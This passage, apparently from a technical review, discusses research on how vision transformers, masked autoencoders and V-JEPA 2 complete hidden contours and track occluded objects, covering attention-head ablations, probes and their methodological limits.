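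These results are all example pictures, with no scores over a larger set of figures, so they don't show how reliably the effects occur. A single example can still be informative, because the pictures being compared are identical near the gap, so any change in how the model fills it must come from the distant parts. Distant parts almost inevitably have some influence in a transformer, because its attention heads can connect any two patches. The dot experiment is more interesting because the drawing changed in a specific way that fits the symmetry of the whole arrangement.

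### Crosses and lobed circles

The scored experiments use two figures for which local and global completion give different answers. One is a cross with a masked region where its fourth arm would be. Local completion continues the nearest edges and gives a straight side, while global completion follows the symmetry and gives a fourth arm. The other is a circle with three round lobes, for which local completion gives a smooth arc and global completion gives a fourth lobe.

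Li and colleagues adapted both figures from *Differentiating Global and Local Contour Completion Using a Dot Localization Paradigm* (Carrigan, Palmer and Kellman, 2016), which used them to measure how precisely people locate a hidden edge. Carrigan and colleagues told 16 students to complete the figures by continuing the visible edges and another 16 to complete them symmetrically. On each trial, a red dot flashed on the occluder for 50 milliseconds, and the student reported whether it fell inside or outside the hidden object. The researchers measured imprecision as the distance between the point at which about 71 percent of answers were "inside" and the point at which about 71 percent were "outside".

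With local completion, this distance averaged about 5 arcminutes for the cross and 8 for the lobed circle (an arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree). With global completion, it was 29 arcminutes larger for the cross and 22 larger for the circle, and the students differed much more from one another. Competition from the local completion doesn't seem to be the reason, because the average imprecision was still 17 to 23 arcminutes in a later experiment with symmetric shapes whose visible edges could not join locally.

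Carrigan and colleagues conclude that people perceive a definite edge only in the local case. They attribute the fourth arm to "recognition from partial information", a less perceptual process that suggests what the object probably looks like without giving its exact outline. Because the students followed instructions, the experiment doesn't show which completion people would choose on their own.

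Li and colleagues made 72 versions of each figure for the masked autoencoder, varying size, rotation, contrast and mask width. They compared the network's drawing with a local and a global reference picture, which differ only inside the mask. For the cross, the average error was 0.050 against the global reference and 0.224 against the local one, so the network tended to draw the fourth arm. For the lobed circle, the errors were 0.050 and 0.074 respectively, so the preference for the global completion was much weaker.

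The fourth arm is better evidence than a completed straight line because it goes against the nearest edges. Testing two images that differ only in whether the opposite arm is present could confirm that the fourth arm depends on the visible arms.

### Texforms as a test of training data

The network might have learned to favour symmetric completions from the photographs it trained on. Li and colleagues tested this with texforms, which are distorted versions of photographs. *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space* describes the original texforms as preserving local texture and coarse form but lacking clear contours or three-dimensional shape, so people can't recognise the particular object. According to *Contributions of early and mid-level visual cortex to high-level object categorization* (Kramer, Chen and colleagues, 2023), people can still tell whether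 a texform shows an animal or an object, and whether the thing is big or small.

Li and colleagues made their versions with a method from Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?* The method starts with random noise and adjusts it until it matches a photograph on certain statistics of a trained VGG network. For two visual features i and j in the same layer, the statistic is

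G(i, j) = Σₓ Aᵢ(x) Aⱼ(x)

where Aᵢ(x) is the activation of feature i at position x. The value is high if the two features tend to occur in the same places. Because the sum runs over all positions, it doesn't record where those places are. A picture that matches on every pair of features can therefore have the right textures and fragments in the wrong arrangement.

The researchers trained two copies of the same pretrained masked autoencoder for another 500 passes, one through 100,000 natural images and the other through texforms of those images. The intended difference between the copies was the spatial organisation of their training images. The table gives the average error against each reference.

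| Figure | Model | Error against local completion | Error against global completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | Original | 0.2245 | 0.0496 |
| Cross | Further trained on natural images | 0.2690 | 0.0731 |
| Cross | Further trained on texforms | 0.0074 | 0.2468 |
| Lobed circle | Original | 0.0735 | 0.0504 |
| Lobed circle | Further trained on natural images | 0.0617 | 0.0666 |
| Lobed circle | Further trained on texforms | 0.0218 | 0.1224 |

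Texform training reversed the preference for the cross. The global error rose from about 0.05 to 0.25, while the local error fell from 0.22 to 0.007. Further training on natural images had a much smaller effect, although it did weaken the slight global preference for the lobed circle until the two errors were nearly equal. (Equal averages don't reveal whether the network drew a grey compromise every time or drew the lobe in only some of the versions.)

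The low local error also shows that texform training had not simply ruined the network's ability to draw artificial figures. But the local reference is easy to match because it has plain background where the arm would be. The network could do well there by spreading the nearest background colour into the gap, without really continuing any contours.

Li and colleagues also tested 20 Kanizsa squares with straight, inward-curving or outward-curving sides. They compared the edges in the drawings with the expected contours, counting an edge as correct if it was within two pixels. They combined precision, the share of drawn edges that were correct, with recall, the share of the expected contour that the network had drawn:

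F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 averaged 0.516 after natural-image training and 0.263 after texform training. In the illustrated example with straight sides, both networks recovered the whole expected contour. For the most strongly outward-curving sides, recall was 1.0 after natural-image training but 0.31 after texform training. These results are for modal completion, but they are further evidence that the damage affects some shapes much more than others.

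The training experiment is good evidence that the images matter, but it is less clear which of their features matter. Texforms lack both clear contours and a normal arrangement of parts, and a network that seldom encounters long outlines may stop drawing them for that reason alone. Training on photographs cut into large, shuffled blocks would be a helpful comparison, since it would disrupt the arrangement of parts but keep many contours intact. Each kind of training was also run only once, and the reported spread is between figures, not between runs. The researchers point out that the experiment started from a network that already had these preferences, so it shows that training can change them but not how they first arose.

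### Earlier evidence on masked training

An earlier test used the same distorted pictures to measure whether networks respond to the arrangement of a whole image. Wen and colleagues presented a photograph with two distorted versions of it, and counted a network as correct if its features for the photograph differed most from its features for the other two. Guessing would score 33 percent. A vision transformer trained as a masked autoencoder scored 93.7 percent, and the same design trained to classify objects scored 54.8 percent. People, who saw the pictures for only 0.8 seconds, scored 85.5 percent. A ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs, the usual remedy for texture bias, scored 52.6 percent, below the 69.4 percent of an ordinary ResNet-50.

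Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) used this test in *From Local Cues to Global Percepts* and also examined activations inside the networks. They reduced the activations of selected attention heads to the few directions of greatest variation and displayed these as colours. In a masked autoencoder, the region of a Kanizsa triangle stood out from the background when the discs were aligned but not when they were misaligned. A convolutional network trained with masking also separated objects from backgrounds in photographs, so the effect does not require a transformer. Fine-tuning networks to classify objects consistently lowered their scores on the odd-one-out test.

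Both kinds of evidence have weaknesses. The two distorted pictures come from the same synthesis process, so a network could pick out the photograph by detecting traces of that process, without registering how the object's parts fit together. The coloured activations show how two regions differ, but not whether the network uses that difference. *From Local Cues to Global Percepts* calls its evidence correlational. The 2026 experiments improve on this by measuring what the network draws and changing its training, input and components.

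### Attention heads and component swaps

To find out which components contribute to completion, Li and colleagues examined the 128 attention heads in the decoder of the network that had been further trained on natural images. They ranked the heads by patching activations in both directions between runs on an aligned contour and a disrupted one. A head ranked high if its activations from the aligned run reduced the error on the disrupted contour and its activations from the disrupted run increased the error on the aligned one.

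They ranked the heads on 24 figures, then ablated the top ones by setting their outputs to zero on 40 other figures. The table gives the error in the missing segment, in thousandths. The last column is calculated from these errors and shows the increase as a share of the difference in error between aligned and disrupted contours.

| Input | Heads removed | Error (thousandths) | Share of the aligned–disrupted difference |
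|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned contour | 0 | 55.96 | 0% |
| Aligned contour | 1 | 60.37 | 17% |
| Aligned contour | 4 | 70.15 | 55% |
| Aligned contour | 8 | 74.41 | 72% |
| Aligned contour | 16 | 77.34 | 83% |
| Aligned contour | 24 | 79.02 | 90% |
| Aligned contour | 32 | 80.68 | 96% |
| Disrupted contour | 0 | 81.69 | 100% |

Removing four heads eliminated more than half of the benefit of an aligned contour, and removing 32 eliminated nearly all of it. This does not establish that these heads are specialised for completing contours, because 32 heads are a quarter of the decoder's total, and removing that many might make any drawing worse. The contour experiment did not include a comparison with randomly chosen heads. The experiment with Kanizsa squares did, and removing top-ranked heads generally did more damage than removing the same number at random, but the researchers ranked and tested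 those heads on the same figures.

They also removed each head individually and compared the effects across tasks. The 16 heads with the largest effect on contour error included none of the top 16 for F1 on Kanizsa squares and two of the top 16 for global preference on the crosses and circles. Two random sets of 16 from the 128 heads would share two on average. This is evidence against a single small group of heads handling every kind of completion. But the tasks used different figures, masks and scores, so the result doesn't show that each kind has its own dedicated heads. *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) finds one head in a different masked-prediction network that can shift completions from convex to concave.

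Li and colleagues also swapped encoders and decoders between the network trained further on natural images and the one trained on texforms. They measured the preference on crosses as

P = (local error − global error) / (local error + global error)

in the region where the two reference pictures disagree. A value of 1 means fully global completion, and −1 means fully local.

| Encoder | Natural-image decoder | Texform decoder |
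|---|---|---|
| Natural-image encoder | +0.831 | −0.589 |
| Texform encoder | −0.974 | −0.953 |

Only the natural-image encoder and decoder together favoured the fourth arm. With the natural-image encoder and the texform decoder, the illustrated examples still show a faint arm. This is consistent with the score, since a uniform mixture of one third arm and two thirds background would give −0.6.

These results don't establish that texform training damaged both components, because each encoder had trained with its own decoder, and a decoder may be unable to use the features of an unfamiliar encoder. The texform encoder might still represent the relation between the arms, but in a form that the natural-image decoder can't use. As a control, researchers could swap components between two networks trained separately on natural images. If those swaps also removed the fourth arm, incompatibility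 would be the likely explanation. A probe on each encoder could test more directly whether it represents the relation.

### A masked gap has no occluder

The distant-context experiments and the crosses make it hard to explain the drawings by adjacent texture alone. But a masked gap differs from an occluded region. When a box covers part of a cross, the observer has to work out which is in front and which the edge between them belongs to. A masked autoencoder receives no patch for the gap, and the mask token marks the exact place for the decoder to fill, so the network doesn't have to work out which pixels to disregard or infer a depth order. Its training, like the original training of OccJEPA's predictor, also rewards it for predicting whatever the photograph showed in the gap, even an occluder.

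Carrigan and colleagues show why the occluder matters for people. They describe a version of a lobed figure with the same visible contours and gaps but no occluder, in which the completed shape appears as an illusory figure in front of the page. They say people do not see a fourth lobe there. The masked autoencoder drew a fourth arm without any occluder. However, its mask is closer to an occluder in one respect, because the network has no information about the masked pixels, while people can see blank page in the illusory figure's gap. The network's behaviour is therefore not quite the opposite of human perception.

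Regularities of the flat image could also explain the successes described here. A network that has learned that patterns often repeat in mirror image could place the missing dot or draw the fourth arm without representing an object in space. Researchers could test this by drawing the cross as a solid object seen at an angle, so that the arms are equally long on the object but not in the image. A network relying on flat mirror symmetry would then draw the missing arm at the wrong length. To test whether the encoder represents a hidden arm, researchers could also train a readout on whole crosses and apply it to crosses with a visible occluder over one arm.

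## Attention heads that affect completion in vision transformers

Li, Lin and colleagues found that removing groups of decoder heads weakened the contours that a masked autoencoder drew, but this doesn't show what any single head contributes. Two studies from 2026 examine individual heads. One identifies a head that affects whether a network fills in the notch of a shape, and the other identifies heads that respond when an edge continues smoothly from one image patch into the next.

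### Darts with a masked notch

In *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers*, Stefan Arnold and Rene Gröbner study BEiT, a vision transformer trained by masked prediction. BEiT predicts visual tokens from a fixed codebook instead of pixels. Each token represents one kind of small image patch, and BEiT assigns every token a probability of filling the gap. It can therefore assign equal probability to a black patch and a white patch, whereas a masked autoencoder would output grey.

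The shapes are darts, which have four sides and look like an arrowhead with a notch at the back. A shape is convex if a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, so the notch makes a dart non-convex. Filling the notch turns the dart into a triangle. This triangle is the dart's convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains it. The region to mask is

M = H(S) \ S

where S is the dart, H(S) is its hull, and the backslash means "without". Arnold and Gröbner made 10,000 black-and-white images of darts with varying positions, orientations, sizes and angles, and masked the patches that cover M. A network that fills the gap with black has chosen the convex completion, and one that fills it with white has kept the notch.

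BEiT reliably favoured the triangle. People also prefer convex shapes, and tend to see the convex side of an edge as the object and the other side as background. Liu, Jacobs and Basri (1999), in *The role of convexity in perceptual completion*, found that convexity strongly affects how people join regions on either side of an occluder, sometimes more than the good continuation of edges does. They measured this indirectly, using the fact that people find it harder to judge which of two regions is nearer when the two group strongly.

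However, BEiT could produce the triangle without any preference about shapes. The gap is a triangle, with the black dart along two of its sides and the white background along the third. Two sides of a triangle are always longer together than the third, so more of the gap's border is black than white. A network that filled the gap with the most common neighbouring colour would therefore complete every dart as a triangle. The square patches make the border more ragged, but it is probably still mostly black.

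### Tracing the preference to particular heads

In a transformer, each patch has a running total called the residual stream. Every attention head adds a list of numbers to it, as do the other components, and BEiT compares the final total with its codebook to give each token a score, or logit. Because the total is a sum, researchers can calculate what each component adds directly to the final scores. This technique is called logit attribution. For a component c, Arnold and Gröbner define

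Attribution(c) = (o · W)[figure] − (o · W)[ground]

where o is the component's output and W is the codebook matrix, which converts that output into token scores. The brackets select the tokens for black patches (figure) and white patches (ground). If a head adds 0.5 to the score for black and 0.2 to the score for white, its attribution is +0.3, which favours filling the notch.

The median attribution of the residual stream stayed near zero for most of the network and moved clearly towards the convex completion only in the last layer, where attributions also varied much more from dart to dart. Arnold and Gröbner conclude that the two completions compete until late in the network. But their method applies the same matrix to every layer, while BEiT applies it only at the end. Earlier layers might already favour one completion in a form that the matrix doesn't pick up, and the last layer might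 only convert it into a form that the matrix does. Training a separate probe on each layer could help distinguish these possibilities.

Head 9 in layer 0, the first layer (L0H9), stood out for its small but consistent effect in favour of the convex completion. Arnold and Gröbner suggest that this early effect helps start the later preference. Heads in later layers had effects in both directions. L9H6 notably favoured keeping the notch, but the heads together favoured the triangle.

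*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) shows that direct logit attribution can be misleading in a language model, because later components may erase what earlier ones wrote to the residual stream. This is a particular concern for an early head like L0H9, whose output has to remain in the residual stream through every later layer to affect the final scores directly. Its attribution alone therefore can't show that it matters.

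### Turning one head down

Arnold and Gröbner therefore intervened on L0H9 with activation scaling, which multiplies a head's output by a number α. An α of 1 leaves the head unchanged, 0 removes its output, and a negative value reverses its effect. They compared BEiT's token probabilities for the gap with two ideal answers, the solid triangle and the notched dart, using a standard similarity measure for probability distributions.

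The predictions were closer to the triangle when L0H9 was unchanged and closer to the dart when α was 0.3. In the illustrated example, BEiT drew the notch at this α instead of filling it. This is better evidence than the attribution scores, because changing the head changed what the network drew.

The controls are limited, though. According to a footnote, the researchers scaled several candidate heads one at a time, from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.1, but the paper shows results only for L0H9 and reports no comparison with randomly chosen heads. Changing any head in the first layer alters the input to all later layers, so other first-layer heads might have a similar effect. Another useful test would be whether turning down L9H6 makes BEiT favour the triangle more strongly, as its opposing role would suggest.

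L0H9 could also be a head that carries the colour of neighbouring patches into the gap. Turning it down would then leave less black there, and this would register on the measure as a move towards the notched dart. Researchers could check by masking a patch in the middle of a solid black triangle, where black is correct whatever shapes the network prefers. If turning L0H9 down made BEiT predict white there too, the head would not be specific to convexity.

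Even a real preference for convexity would only be a prior, an expectation about shapes in general. BEiT would apply it to every dart and would be wrong whenever the hidden part had a notch. To represent the hidden part of a particular object, a model must also be able to override the prior with evidence about that object. Researchers could test this by placing the masked dart in a row of identical darts with visible notches, and then in a row of triangles. If BEiT kept the notch among the darts but filled it among the triangles, its completion would depend on evidence about the object as well as on the prior.

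### Convexity in other networks

Li, Wen and colleagues had already found signs of a convexity preference in a masked autoencoder. In example pictures that could be seen as either a convex or a concave object, the activations for the convex region resembled those for objects in photographs. Adding a border reversed the preference in one example.

*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* reports scores for 25 networks. Its probes were trained on photographs to label patches as object or background, and were also tested on artificial images. One set of images contained a random shape surrounded by background. In another, a curve divided the image in two, and the convex side counted as the object. In a third, the object was a pair of mirror-symmetric columns. The table gives the percentage of patches labelled correctly for some of the networks.

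| Network | Photographs | Same scenes, random textures | Surrounded shape | Convex region | Symmetric columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEiT-3, large | 98.1 | 98.6 | 98.6 | 73.0 | 50.1 |
| BEiT, large | 98.0 | 95.4 | 95.6 | 65.9 | 51.4 |
| BEiT, base | 97.8 | 92.8 | 89.9 | 63.2 | 51.0 |
| Masked autoencoder, large | 98.1 | 94.7 | 93.1 | 62.2 | 50.2 |
| FlexiViT, base | 95.8 | 85.8 | 78.7 | 55.5 | 50.4 |
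| Patch position only | 79.8 | 79.8 | 72.1 | 53.1 | 50.1 |

Most networks still separated object from background when the textures were random, so texture can't explain their success. But a rule that picks out the object by its area, given a perfect division of the image into regions, scores 94.4 percent on the same images, so the result isn't decisive evidence that the networks are sensitive to shape. The surrounded shapes are a better test because the area rule scores only 66.0 percent on them, and the best networks score far higher.

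Convexity had a much weaker effect. Probes trained on the convexity images reached 93.5 percent for the base version of BEiT, so its activations contain enough information to identify the convex side. But the probe trained on photographs scored only 63.2 percent, which suggests that BEiT doesn't link convexity closely to being an object. This fits poorly with the idea that convexity dominates BEiT's perception of shapes, although labelling a visible region differs from filling a gap, and the two studies may not have used the same version of the model.

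The masked autoencoder that drew a cross's missing fourth arm in the completion experiments was evidently sensitive to symmetry, yet the one in the table showed no tendency to treat symmetric regions as objects. A network can apparently use a regularity for one purpose but not for another. The study's researchers note that their probes don't show how figure-ground information affects anything else the network does.

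### Which patches belong together

If a tree trunk hides the middle of a deer, completing the deer requires linking the visible pieces on either side. Researchers call the grouping of features or parts into one object "binding". In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) tested for binding by training probes to decide whether two patches of a photograph belonged to the same object.

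An ordinary linear probe is poorly suited to this, because it only adds up evidence from the two patches. Suppose that a feature has the value +1 for every patch of one deer and −1 for every patch of another. Two patches of the same deer then sum to +2 or −2, and patches of different deer sum to 0, so no single cut-off separates "same" from "different". Multiplying the values works, since the product is +1 for the same deer and −1 for different ones. The researchers therefore used a quadratic probe, which in simplified form is

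P(same object) = σ(xᵀWy + b)

where x and y are the activations for the two patches, W and b are learned, and σ maps the result to between 0 and 1. The matrix W specifies which products of features to use and how much weight each gets.

Always answering "different" would have been right for 72.6 percent of the pairs. The quadratic probe reached 90.2 percent with DINOv2-Large, a network trained without labels to give consistent features for different views of the same image. It reached 84.2 percent with a transformer trained to classify objects and 82.9 percent with CLIP, but only 76.3 percent with a masked autoencoder. The quadratic probe also outperformed one that first assigned each patch to a category, so the activations distinguish some objects within a category. In one example, the quadratic probe separated overlapping deer and linked disconnected regions of the same animal.

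This separation was less reliable in later layers. In a test picture with several red cars, DINOv2's middle layers kept the cars apart, but its later layers increasingly grouped them together.

To test whether the network uses this information, the researchers shuffled the part of the activations that their probe read and trained new segmentation heads. The score for outlining individual objects fell from 35.1 to 28.2. Giving every patch the average signal for its true object raised the score to 37.0, but that signal came from human-drawn masks, so it supplied part of the answer. Li, Salehi and colleagues say they haven't established a causal link between binding and performance on such tasks.

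High average accuracy can also hide a dependence on distance, because two patches of the same object usually lie close together. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, fitted the probability that a probe links two patches of the same object with

P(d) = a·e^(−d/λ) + c

where d is the distance between the patches, λ sets how quickly the link weakens, and c is the level at which it stops falling. In DINOv3, tested on photographs of everyday scenes, the probability fell from 0.69 for the closest patches to 0.44 for patches more than 15 apart. Singal found that the part that remains at long distances is related to an object's category. The probes were 12 to 13 points worse at separating two objects of the same category than two of different categories.

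Occlusion seemed to make little difference. The probes at first did 8 to 10 points better on partly hidden objects, but these tended to be larger, and the advantage disappeared when Singal compared objects of similar size. This doesn't establish that the networks link pieces across an occluder, because an object counted as occluded if anything hid part of it, so the two patches could still lie side by side in its visible part. A more direct test would compare pairs of patches separated by an occluder with equally distant pairs that have nothing between them.

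### Heads that follow continuous edges

The binding probes don't show which cues a network uses to group patches. In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) tested one possible cue, the continuity of an object's outline. They showed seven pretrained transformers pictures of two identical coloured blobs and trained quadratic probes to tell whether two patches belonged to the same blob. They placed the blobs close together so that the distance between patches would be a poor guide on its own.

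They then tested the probes on pictures they had scrambled by either rotating each patch in place or shuffling the patches within the object. Both methods keep the content of the patches but break the outline. The researchers repeated the experiment with open curves instead of blobs. The table gives the best accuracy in any layer. For scrambled pictures, it uses the higher of the two scores.

| Network | Blobs, intact | Blobs, scrambled | Curves, intact | Curves, scrambled |
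|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 91.2% | 85.1% | 86.9% | 76.3% |
| DINOv2 | 98.7% | 87.2% | 97.3% | 80.7% |
| Masked autoencoder | 99.0% | 87.3% | 95.3% | 79.2% |
| Classifier, small patches | 95.5% | 84.7% | 89.4% | 77.7% |
| Classifier, large patches | 95.5% | 83.6% | 90.9% | 75.3% |
| CLIP, small patches | 91.3% | 81.3% | 89.9% | 80.5% |
| CLIP, large patches | 90.4% | 82.8% | 87.2% | 76.0% |

Breaking the outline lowered accuracy for every network, but accuracy on scrambled pictures stayed far above the roughly 50 percent expected from guessing, so most of the probes' success must come from other cues, such as nearness. Part of the drop could also come from unfamiliarity, since the probes had trained only on intact objects. Training a second set of probes on scrambled pictures would show how much.

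The masked autoencoder had the highest score on blobs, although it had done poorly on photographs in the earlier binding study. The two tasks may require different information, since blobs have clear outlines and no texture, while grouping the parts of a person or a car in a photograph may require knowing what they look like. A low score on photographs therefore doesn't mean that a network can't group simple shapes.

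Next, Tartaglini and Lepori looked for attention heads that respond to continuity. They took one patch on a blob's outline and measured how strongly each head attended to it from the neighbouring patches that the outline also crosses. They compared this with the attention when they had rotated the patch so that its edge no longer joined up:

Continuity index = attention to the aligned patch / attention to the rotated patch

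If a head's attention is 0.40 with the patch aligned and 0.05 with it rotated, the index is 8. The researchers raised any value below 1 to 1, so the index doesn't identify heads that prefer broken outlines. For the highest-scoring heads, the index peaked when the edges lined up and fell as the researchers gradually slid the patch out of line.

Most of these heads were in the first four layers. Untrained networks had an index of 1 everywhere except in the first layer, so training seems to produce the effect in the later layers. To test whether the same heads stood out with other pictures, Tartaglini and Lepori compared the scores of all 144 heads in each network across blobs, curves and objects from ImageNet photographs. The average correlation between datasets was 0.664, so the scores on one dataset typically account for about 44 percent of the variation in another's. That is fairly consistent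 for such different pictures, but some heads may respond only to some of them.

### Ablating the continuity heads

Tartaglini and Lepori then tested whether these heads contribute to binding. For each layer they probed, they ablated the five heads with the highest continuity index in the preceding layers. They replaced each head's output with its average, so that it no longer varied with the picture. They measured

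Selectivity = drop in accuracy on intact objects − drop in accuracy on scrambled objects

A drop of 10 points on intact objects and 4 on scrambled ones would give a selectivity of 6 points. A positive value suggests that the heads matter for continuity and that removing them does more than damage the activations in general.

In each network, at least one layer showed a selective effect. But the main results include only the most selective layer for each network, which makes the effect look more consistent than it may be. For each layer, the researchers also ablated 20 random sets of heads, each with the same number of heads from each earlier layer as the continuity set. The continuity heads were typically more selective than these sets in at least one layer per network. This test is easy to pass by chance, because a random set would beat three quarters of the others in about three of a network's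 12 layers.

However, many networks have more than five heads that respond to continuity, so some of the random sets probably included a few, which would make the difference look smaller than it is. Tartaglini and Lepori call the ablation results positive but "somewhat preliminary". The random controls still make this a better test of specificity than the test on L0H9, for which no such comparison is available.

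The experiment is less informative about completion, because every edge was visible and the heads only had to relate neighbouring patches. A straightforward extension would cover the middle patch with an occluder and measure attention between the patches on either side. If a head attended more when the two visible edges lined up across the occluder, it would be useful for local completion, but it still wouldn't need to represent the shape of the hidden part.

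### Internal effects that don't reach the output

The continuity experiment also measured only what a probe could decode, so it doesn't show whether removing the heads would change the network's behaviour. Ranka and Chopra (2026), in *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures*, found a case where what a probe could decode didn't match what affected the network's behaviour. They studied networks that, like Stable Diffusion, learn to remove noise from images. They used 35 colour illusions, each with two regions of identical colour that look different to people because of their surroundings.

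In the middle of a denoising network trained on pictures of churches, the activations for the two regions differed. The researchers ablated 140 channels that responded to the illusion, where a channel is one feature's activations across the image. This reduced the difference in a later layer by 43.8 percent, while ablating 140 random channels reduced it by 4.7 percent on average. When they chose the channels without using the picture they were testing, the median reduction was 21.8 percent. The effect seems real, but choosing and testing channels on the same pictures had roughly doubled the measured reduction.

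Ranka and Chopra then copied the activations for an illusion into a run on a matching picture without the misleading surroundings. In the four networks they tested this way, the copied activations did not measurably change the colours of the output. They call such representations "perceptual phantoms" because the representations affect later processing inside the network but not the picture it produces.

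The lack of an effect on the output may be correct behaviour. The two regions are the same colour, and a denoising network learns to reproduce the actual colours, so its training would favour keeping the illusion out of the picture even if the network represented it strongly. Training also may not create the internal effect in every case. In a transformer-based denoiser, the largest standardised difference between the regions was 0.711 after training, but one untrained copy reached 0.741.

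These illusions involve colour rather than hidden objects, so they are not evidence about amodal completion. The method is still relevant to the continuity heads, because their contribution to binding might also not affect the model's output. The masked autoencoder would be convenient for testing this, since it contains continuity heads and draws its predictions. Researchers could mask the middle of a line, ablate those heads, and see whether the drawn line breaks more often than after ablating the same number of random heads from the same layers.

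## A ball that goes out of sight in V-JEPA 2

A square with one corner covered still has visible edges that suggest how the shape continues, but a ball that has rolled completely behind a wall has none. A network can represent the ball only by carrying information over from earlier frames, as people do when they keep track of a hidden object's existence and location. Psychologists call this ability object permanence.

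V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, is a good network to test for representations of hidden objects because it learned by predicting missing parts of videos. It also scores well on a benchmark modelled on infant research. But a network may be able to pass that benchmark while retaining little information about the hidden object, so researchers have begun to examine V-JEPA 2's predictions directly.

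### Surprise in infants and networks

Infants can't say what they expect, so psychologists use the violation-of-expectation method. They show infants a possible event and an impossible one and time how long the infants look at each. If infants look longer when a ball rolls behind a screen and never comes out, they presumably expected it to reappear. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites such experiments as evidence that infants represent hidden objects by about 3.5 months and have expectations about containers well before their first birthday.

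*IntPhys 2019* (Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues, 2018) adapted the method for video networks. In a typical scene, a screen rises in front of one or two objects and then drops to show one or two. This gives two possible clips, in which the number of objects stays the same, and two impossible ones, in which it changes. The possible pair and the impossible pair contain the same frames, so no single frame shows whether a clip is possible. The network gives each clip a plausibility score, and it is right about a set of four if the possible clips have the higher total. In other sets, objects in the impossible clips change shape or follow discontinuous paths.

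However, half of the impossible events happen in plain sight, and *Occlusion resistant learning of intuitive physics from videos* (2020) describes these as relatively easy to detect. One of the original baseline networks misjudged 7 to 9 percent of the visible violations of permanence and did no better than guessing on the hidden ones, misjudging about half. A network that caught every visible violation and guessed on the rest would score 75 percent. When people rated single clips from the permanence scenes, their error rate was also higher for hidden events (30 percent) than for visible ones (18 percent).

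V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, scored 98 percent when Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested it on pairs of clips. They let the model predict features of upcoming frames and defined

Surprise = ‖predicted features − actual features‖₁

where the double bars with a 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences. The clip with the higher average surprise counted as the impossible one. Untrained copies of the network scored close to chance, and so did VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels instead of features.

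A score of 98 percent is far above 75, so V-JEPA must have detected most of the hidden violations too. But it may have done so by forecasting. The researchers used whichever context length gave the best score, and short contexts tended to work best. If the model sees two frames that show a ball and has to predict the next 14, it can forecast where the ball will come out without retaining an object that is already hidden. Garrido and colleagues suggest in an appendix that V-JEPA might struggle if the ball appeared early in the context and was then hidden, but they did not test this.

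V-JEPA 2 did much worse on a harder benchmark in which every scene involves occlusion. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) reports that V-JEPA 2 scored 87.2 percent on the older benchmark but 57.5 percent on the new one, where people scored 96.4 percent and guessing gives 50. The new scenes also have realistic backgrounds, longer occlusions and sometimes a moving camera, so the drop could have several causes.

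### How V-JEPA 2 fills in missing video

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained the model on 22 million videos and images, with more than a million hours of video. As in the V-JEPA 2.1 model behind OccJEPA, an encoder turns the visible blocks of a clip into features, and a predictor estimates the features of the missing blocks. Training minimises

Loss = ‖P(E(visible blocks), mask tokens) − Ē(whole clip)‖₁

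over the missing blocks, where E is the encoder, P is the predictor and Ē is a slowly updated copy of the encoder.

Because this loss is an absolute error, an uncertain predictor minimises its expected error by outputting the median of the possible values, not the average, as it would under the squared error used for masked autoencoders. Suppose a feature is 1 if a ball is in a certain place and 0 if it isn't, and the ball is there 40 percent of the time. Predicting 0 gives an expected error of 0.4, predicting 0.4 gives 0.48, and predicting 1 gives 0.6, so the best prediction is "no ball". A prediction without a ball therefore doesn't prove that the predictor has lost all information about it.

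### Two scenes that differ only behind the mask

In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Peng Xie and Amr Alanwar examine the predictor's estimate for the exact place where a hidden ball should be. The encoder and predictor stay frozen throughout. The test has five steps:

1. They render a ball rolling at constant speed across a textured background, with up to four moving rectangles elsewhere in the scene. Halfway through, the ball either keeps rolling or vanishes. These two clips form a minimal pair, since they differ only in the band along the ball's path after that moment.
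2. They remove the band from the encoder's input from that moment on, so the input is the same for both clips.
3. The predictor estimates the missing features.
4. The encoder processes both complete clips, which gives reference features for "present" and "absent".
5. They compare the prediction with both references in a small region around the ball's expected position.

They do this for 60 scenes and report the share in which the prediction is closer to "present". In a second version, the ball stops just before it is hidden, so the predictor doesn't have to estimate how far it has rolled. In a third, an opaque box closes over the ball and later opens. Only this version has a visible occluder, because the other two delete part of the input, as with masked autoencoders.

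The researchers also measure how much nearer the prediction is to one reference than to the other:

e = (‖ẑ − z_absent‖₁ − ‖ẑ − z_present‖₁) / ‖z_present − z_absent‖₁

Here ẑ is the prediction and the two z's are the references. e is the distance from the prediction to "absent" minus its distance to "present", divided by the distance between the two references. A positive value means the prediction is nearer to "present".

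For ViT-H, the middle of the three model sizes, e averaged +0.014 just after a moving ball was hidden and −0.030 about a quarter of a second later. On a scale where the references are 100 units apart, the prediction went from 1.4 units nearer to "present" to 3 units nearer to "absent". This small shift reduced the share of scenes read as "present" from 92 percent to 0, so the percentages make the loss look more abrupt than it was.

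For comparison, e was −0.094 at the second time point when the researchers had never drawn a ball, so the earlier view of the ball was still affecting the prediction. To estimate how much, they measured how far the prediction lay along the line from "absent" (0) to "present" (1). About half a second after the ball was hidden, the value was 0.43, compared with 0.14 when there had never been a ball and 0.87 when they copied the features from the ball's last visible position. Measured from the no-ball value, the predictor kept about 40 percent of what copying would have kept.

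### Moving, stationary and boxed balls

The table shows the percentage of scenes read as "present", by time since the ball was last visible. "Never drawn" refers to scenes with the same mask but no ball.

| Ball and model | 0 s | 0.27 s | 0.53 s | 1.07 s | 1.60 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving, ViT-L (smallest) | 58 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
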